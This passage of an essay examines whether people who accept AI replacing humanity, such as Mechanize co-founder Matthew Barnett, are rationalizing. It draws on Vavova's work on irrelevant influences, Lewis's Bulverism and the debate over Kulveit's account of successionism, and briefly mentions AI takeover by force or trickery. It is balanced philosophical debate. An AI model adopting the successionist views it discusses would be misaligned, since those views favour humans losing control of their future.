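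Barnett argues that if he were reasoning from self-interest, he could have kept quiet, or started a company that advertised its concern for safety while making AI more capable. He also doubts that writing essays is the most profitable use of his time. These are good reasons to think he isn't just saying whatever makes him money. They do less to rule out that he wants to think well of his work, since a person with that motive would enjoy defending it.

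His views may have lost him some goodwill among effective altruists, many of whom want to slow AI down, but apparently not much. Readers of their forum gave his April 2024 post 134 points, and one thanked him for "holding the pole of these perspectives". Barnett thinks social groups influence people's views far more than money does. If he is right, it would help to know who his friends were in 2023 and who they are now, but we can't learn that from his posts.

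On the third test, Barnett does apply his principle to humans. In an undated comment, he compares us to hunter-gatherers, who would have seen farming as a threat to everything that mattered. He thinks the change was good overall despite enormous costs, and says he is happy to accept a similar loss of the world we know. He has also said that it would be bad to leave large numbers of people to die destitute, whether humans or AIs caused it. His position is fairly consistent, though it is easier to accept the losses of people who lived thousands of years ago than one's own.

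The test of changing what the likely AI is like is harder to apply to him. He wrote in February 2024 that if what matters is satisfying preferences, AIs may not need to be conscious to count morally, so learning that AIs feel nothing might not change his mind. He stated this argument more than a year before Mechanize existed, which makes it more likely to be part of his actual view than a spare argument he keeps ready, as a critic could say. His acceptance also has limits. He said in April 2024 that he probably wouldn't cure ageing if doing so raised the probability of human extinction by about 40 percentage points.

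There is less evidence about whether he examines both sides equally. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accusing their critics of making claims that no evidence could refute. To apply the same standard to themselves, they would have to say what evidence would refute their own claim that full automation is inevitable.

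Barnett's record therefore makes it unlikely that founding Mechanize caused him to accept AI replacement. It is more likely that he founded the company because he already thought that AI would do a lot of good and that AIs could deserve some control of the future. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly disagrees with the founders, says in *You Better Mechanize* that their decision to start the company seems "highly overdetermined" by what they believed. But Barnett still has his stake in the company, so nobody can yet see whether he would keep his view without it.

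### Tests to use on oneself

A person who wonders whether she is rationalizing has an advantage over her critics, since she can be honest in private. She may also have little trouble noticing her bias. Cusimano and Lombrozo challenge the usual assumption that people are unaware of such biases. They argue in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* that people can recognize when moral concerns are biasing their reasoning and still approve of it. A person who wants AI replacement to be good might therefore need to do more than notice that desire.

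She could write down which of her reasons matters most and what she would think if it turned out to be false, then date the note and put it away, ideally before her next shares vest or she starts a new job. If that reason later proves false and she no longer thinks it was important, she can check what she wrote.

She could also ask a friend to rewrite her favourite argument to be about another country replacing hers, then read it as if a stranger had sent it. Or she could imagine that her company had closed and nobody would ever ask her to defend it again. If she feels relieved that she can now admit AI replacement would be terrible, that suggests her acceptance of it may have been a rationalization.

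Joe, who stopped minding the idea of AI replacing humanity when he lost hope, could record how he feels about it on good days and bad days. If he accepts it only after reading frightening news, his acceptance is probably a way to comfort himself.

People who reject AI replacement can use the same tests. A father who is certain that it would be monstrous could ask whether he would be equally certain if he had no children. He could also ask which of his objections would remain if the AIs were kind, conscious and happy to let his family live in peace.

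## Whether a motive counts against the view itself

Suppose the diary of Ines, the imaginary AI engineer, shows that she first approved of AI replacing humanity the week a colleague asked how she could live with her work. Suppose also that she turned against it soon after losing her stake in AI. She was almost certainly rationalizing, but we still don't know whether replacement would be bad.

### Explaining before refuting

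Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing and picturing a snake biting its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, even though daydreams are an unreliable way to learn chemistry.

C. S. Lewis named a related mistake "Bulverism" in an essay from the 1940s. He invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. Bulver's mother replied that her husband only said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that he never had to refute anyone, because he could assume his opponents were wrong and explain how they had become so silly. Lewis thought we should show that a person is wrong before we explain what led them to the error.

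Lewis also imagined a man who believes he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to check his sums rather than study his psychology. If the sums are right, his wishes don't matter.

We can check some of Ines's reasoning in the same way, but nobody can complete the calculation without knowing whether future AIs will be conscious. When arguments can't settle a question, people have to rely partly on one another's judgement, so it matters what might have distorted that judgement.

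### When a belief's origin matters

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between truths that depend only on the meanings of words and truths that depend on facts, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

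In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when a discovery like Cohen's should make someone less confident in a belief. She calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. By this definition, Ines's shares are irrelevant to whether AI replacement would be bad. But nearly all beliefs have some irrelevant influence in their history, and giving up all those beliefs would be absurd.

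Ronald Dworkin thought that such influences never matter. If Cohen has good reasons for his belief, he can count himself lucky that Oxford led him to it. Vavova disagrees. She argues that if you learn that somebody hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should start to doubt it, even though the hypnosis isn't evidence about what the capital is.

Roger White argued in 2010 that the worry is really about disagreement. He thinks Cohen should be troubled that intelligent people at Harvard think he is wrong, but that Cohen's own history gives him no further reason for doubt. If White is right, Ines learns very little from hearing about her motive, since she already knew that most people disagree with her. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everybody into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but the belief would be no more reliable. On Vavova's view,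 Ines's motive could give her a reason for doubt even if everyone she knew approved of AI replacement.

Vavova's main example is an imaginary experiment in which people read data about whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the data convincing. The experimenters then tell her that they used subliminal cues to push half the participants towards that conclusion, and that they can't say which half she was in. She can't reasonably conclude that she was in the half that wasn't pushed because pets do help. That argument relies on her reading of the data, which is what's in doubt. An experimenter might also have been influenced by subliminal cues at some point, but she needn't worry without evidence that she was.

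Vavova concludes from this that if you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken, you should adjust your confidence to match, as far as you can. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. Being mistaken includes being biased or overconfident as well as being wrong.

Suppose the participant would be 90% confident that pets help if she knew she had read the data properly, and 50% confident if she had to ignore the data. If there is an even chance that the cues misled her, she should be about 70% confident.

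If a study found that laboratory jobs had doubled acceptance of AI replacement, a builder who accepts it would be in a similar position, since there would be a roughly even chance that her job caused her view. Without such a study, she has less reason for doubt than the participant but more than the experimenter. She knows that she has a stake and that stakes have biased people in other experiments, but she doesn't know how likely it is that hers has biased her.

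In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi thinks a person in a gray case has a reason to do something about the worry. Most builders who have thought carefully about AI replacement and accept it are probably in a gray case. Ines could keep her view for now but ask a critic to go through her reasoning.

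Ines might object that there is more than one reasonable view of what makes a future good, so her motive can't have led her into error. Vavova answers a general version of this objection by pointing out that people can still break their own standards. If Ines thinks it is wrong to sacrifice some people to make others happier, but makes an exception when the others are AIs, she may have made a mistake by her own standards.

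### The argument and the witness

Proving Ines's motive does not change how good her argument is. Ruth, who reached the same view reluctantly, could make the same argument, and Ines's shares would be irrelevant to it.

Her motive does count against her testimony. Suppose a reader can't judge the arguments and is 50% confident that AI replacement would be acceptable. Suppose also that an unbiased expert would get the answer right 80% of the time. Hearing one approve should then raise the reader's confidence to 80%. But if half of builders would approve whatever the truth was, and the other half are as reliable as the unbiased expert, builders would approve 90% of the time if replacement was acceptable and 60% of the time if it wasn't. A builder's approval should therefore raise the reader's confidence only to 60%.

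If a builder in this example objects to AI replacement, the reader's confidence should fall to 20%, just as it would if an unbiased expert objected, because the motive never leads anyone to object. Warnings from builders such as Geoffrey Hinton are persuasive partly for this reason, although they are mostly about how likely a catastrophe is.

Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on what kind of future would be good, so readers rarely have to take a builder's word on that. They depend on builders much more for facts about unreleased systems. If a laboratory reported that its newest model seemed to have feelings, outsiders couldn't easily check, and they would have good reason to ask what the staff wanted to find.

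People should also be careful about treating a view's popularity as evidence. If successionism spreads because it comforts people, a thousand new successionists add very little to the case for it.

### The replies to Kulveit

Jan Kulveit's hypothesis that successionism spreads by relieving tension drew several objections in the discussion under *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. One reader worried that explanations like this would undermine almost any belief, including the belief that AI is dangerous. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that fear of AI appeals to people partly because they feel they have a secret, high-stakes insight. The reader thought this might be true of some people but clearly wasn't why most thoughtful people worry, and found Kulveit's similar explanation of successionism no more convincing.

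Vavova's distinction between possible and probable error answers part of this objection. Anyone might hold a belief for comfort, but that possibility alone is no reason to give the belief up. Good evidence that successionists hold their view for comfort would count against their judgement, but not against anyone else's. Kulveit offers a plausible explanation, but not that kind of evidence.

Kulveit replied that he doesn't think most ideas spread by relieving tension. Many spread because they are useful, like the rule that drivers should stop at red lights. Successionism doesn't help people predict events, make things or cooperate, so he thinks something else must explain its spread, and he doubts that it is the quality of the arguments. He wrote that questions about value and the far future are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for basically any position. People without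 philosophical skill and discipline will probably settle on whatever theory of value suits beliefs they adopted for other reasons.

The difficulty of these questions is an equally good reason to distrust clever arguments for and against AI replacement. Kulveit could say that opponents don't need a clever argument, since they start from the ordinary view that it would be terrible for everyone to die. That seems fair, although ordinary moral views have sometimes been badly wrong. His point about usefulness is weaker. Concern for farm animals doesn't help people predict events or make things either, yet arguments have persuaded some people to stop eating meat.

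He also said that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and that people with some competence in philosophy see clear mistakes in the reasons given for them. If he is right, this counts against successionism in particular, but he cites no survey.

Another reader complained that saying an idea spreads because it is convenient for one's enemies is a very old move, and that talking about "memetics" makes the charge sound scientific without any work that might prove it false. This is only partly fair to Kulveit, because surveys could prove him wrong about when and where successionism will spread, though nobody seems to have done them.

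Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed with Kulveit that people underrate how powerfully ideas can spread for reasons other than truth. But like Lewis, he thought it was bad form to speculate about opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He wanted three separate posts: a neutral one about how ideologies spread, one arguing against successionism, and one explaining its appeal. He said somebody could write much the same essay about AI safety. He thought the AI safety side had developed a new weapon, more sophisticated than calling people neurotic.

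Kulveit answered that he had similar concerns about belief in doom and had made notes for an essay on it. He also remarked that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost whatever the ideology. If he is right, readers should be wary of their own reaction to his essay, because an explanation that makes people doubt true beliefs as readily as false ones is no evidence of whether a belief is true.

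An exchange between two readers illustrates Ngo's worry about escalation. One had turned Kulveit's arguments into soundbites, including "AI Replacement is Literally Fascism", and felt bad about "manufacturing ammunition" after seeing Ngo's comment. The other replied that surviving means winning, winning means fighting, and fighting takes good ammunition. A successionist who read this would have little reason to keep arguing politely.

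Kulveit mainly hopes that people will use his explanation on themselves, pausing when an idea about AI conveniently makes them the hero. They don't commit Lewis's fallacy by doing this, because they can then check their own reasoning.

### What opponents of replacement want

People who oppose AI replacement have motives too. They want to live, and they love other people. Some also earn money or respect by warning of disaster. A safety organisation would struggle to raise funds if donors stopped believing that AI was dangerous. Someone who thinks she is helping to save the world has a strong sense of purpose, and she sees herself as a hero at least as much as someone building AI does.

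These motives favour different beliefs:

| Motive | Belief it favours | Does the motive bear on whether the belief is true? |
|---|---|---|
| A builder's shares | The risk is low | No |
| A builder's pride in her work | AI replacement would be good | No |
| A campaigner's funding and status | The risk is high, but people can reduce it | No |
| The wish to live | The risk is low | No |
| The wish to live | It would be bad if AI killed everyone | Yes |

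A campaigner's funding gives her a reason to exaggerate the danger, but not to decide that extinction would be bad. Nearly all her donors already believe it would be. Her motives are therefore a reason to check her forecast carefully, but they are almost no evidence about whether her values are biased.

The wish to live appears twice in the table because an influence can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Wanting to survive is not evidence that AI is safe. But killing people is bad partly because they want to go on living, so their wish is a reason against killing them as well as a possible source of bias. A builder's wish to keep her money also matters, since losing it would harm her, but that harm is far smaller than the loss of eight billion lives.

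A successionist can accept that wanting to live is a reason to reject extinction and still say that the happiness of trillions of AIs would matter more. Opponents then have to weigh their own lives against the AIs' happiness, and wanting to live could easily bias them. For example, they might insist, without having looked into it, that no machine could ever feel anything. Wanting to live gives them no reason to believe that.

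The charge that opponents favour their own species works in a similar way. A mother who feeds her own son before other people's children isn't making a mistake. But if she also claims that he was the best singer at the school concert, her love for him makes her a poor judge of his singing. Likewise, a person can side with humanity because it is her own kind without believing that humans are worth more than any possible AI. If she does believe that, she should ask whether she believes it out of loyalty.

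Successionists could try to explain away this loyalty as a product of evolution. Our ancestors cared about their children because doing so helped them pass on their genes, so we would love our own kind whether or not humans were especially valuable. But evolution also made us dislike pain and like happiness. A successionist who dismisses love of humanity because it evolved would have trouble explaining why happy AIs would be good.

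### Whether the charges cancel out

If both sides have motives, a reader should give less weight to what each says. It doesn't follow that their views are equally likely to be right. One side may have the better arguments, and the motives may differ in strength or affect different beliefs.

Slaveholders had a stake in believing that slavery was justified, and enslaved people in believing that it was wrong. These motives weren't equivalent, because the enslaved people's wish to be free was a large part of what made slavery wrong. Opponents of AI replacement can say the same about the wish to live. But successionists can reverse the comparison, as Larry Page did when he warned against enslaving digital minds. They can cast AIs as the slaves and humans as the owners who don't want to give up control. Which comparison is better depends mainly on whether AIs have wishes that we would be thwarting,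 and we can't learn that from either side's motives.

Motives may matter most in the wider dispute about how dangerous AI is. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and 2026, breaking each guest's case into premises and finding where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, about two thirds of the basic disagreements were about forecasts or cause and effect, while 11% were about what is desirable.

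The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why the guests argue as they do, so their results can't show that either camp is biased. But if motives are influencing this dispute, they are probably distorting forecasts more than values, which would be good news because events can prove a forecast wrong. Speakers often leave their values unstated, though, and the models had to infer more than 40% of the value premises. The optimists also weren't necessarily successionists. Their main arguments included that superintelligence isn't close and that AI won't have the drives that would make it dangerous. The disagreement over accepting AI replacement is much more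 about values, so better forecasts would do less to settle it.

Koçak and colleagues note that disagreements about forecasts could become conflicts over identity and values. Accusing one side of wanting everyone dead, and the other of scaring people to get grants, seems likely to cause this.

### Deciding for other people

Ines could be sincere, well informed and right about AI replacement, and still be the wrong person to decide whether it happens. A judge who owns shares in a company shouldn't hear a case against it, even if nobody can prove that the shares would influence her. Similarly, critics can object to Ines as a decision-maker just by showing that she has a conflict of interest. They don't need to show that the conflict produced her belief, which is the claim they have the least evidence for.

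The same rule applies to her critics. An organisation that raises money by warning of catastrophe has a conflict of interest when it estimates how likely a catastrophe is, so a government shouldn't rely on its estimate alone.

A successionist might answer that no human could judge impartially, because everybody has a stake in humanity's survival. But people don't have to be impartial to refuse to be replaced by AI, just as a patient doesn't have to be impartial to turn down an operation on her own body. People are entitled to a say in whether they live or keep control of their future, however self-interested they are.

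Kulveit makes a related argument about legitimacy. Most humans want their children to inherit the future, so he thinks successionists would mostly need force or trickery to succeed. Even Matthew Barnett objects to a takeover by force. This objection would be much weaker if people handed over control willingly and understood what they were agreeing to.

Kulveit adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all the humans who might live in future. Successionists can reply that AIs who might live in future deserve the same consideration, and that a permanent ban on creating them would also be a decision on others' behalf. But people could lift a ban after a hundred years and let AIs succeed them, whereas nobody can reverse human extinction. Waiting would have drawbacks, especially for people whom AI might have cured, but it would leave the decision to people who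 may know whether AIs have minds.
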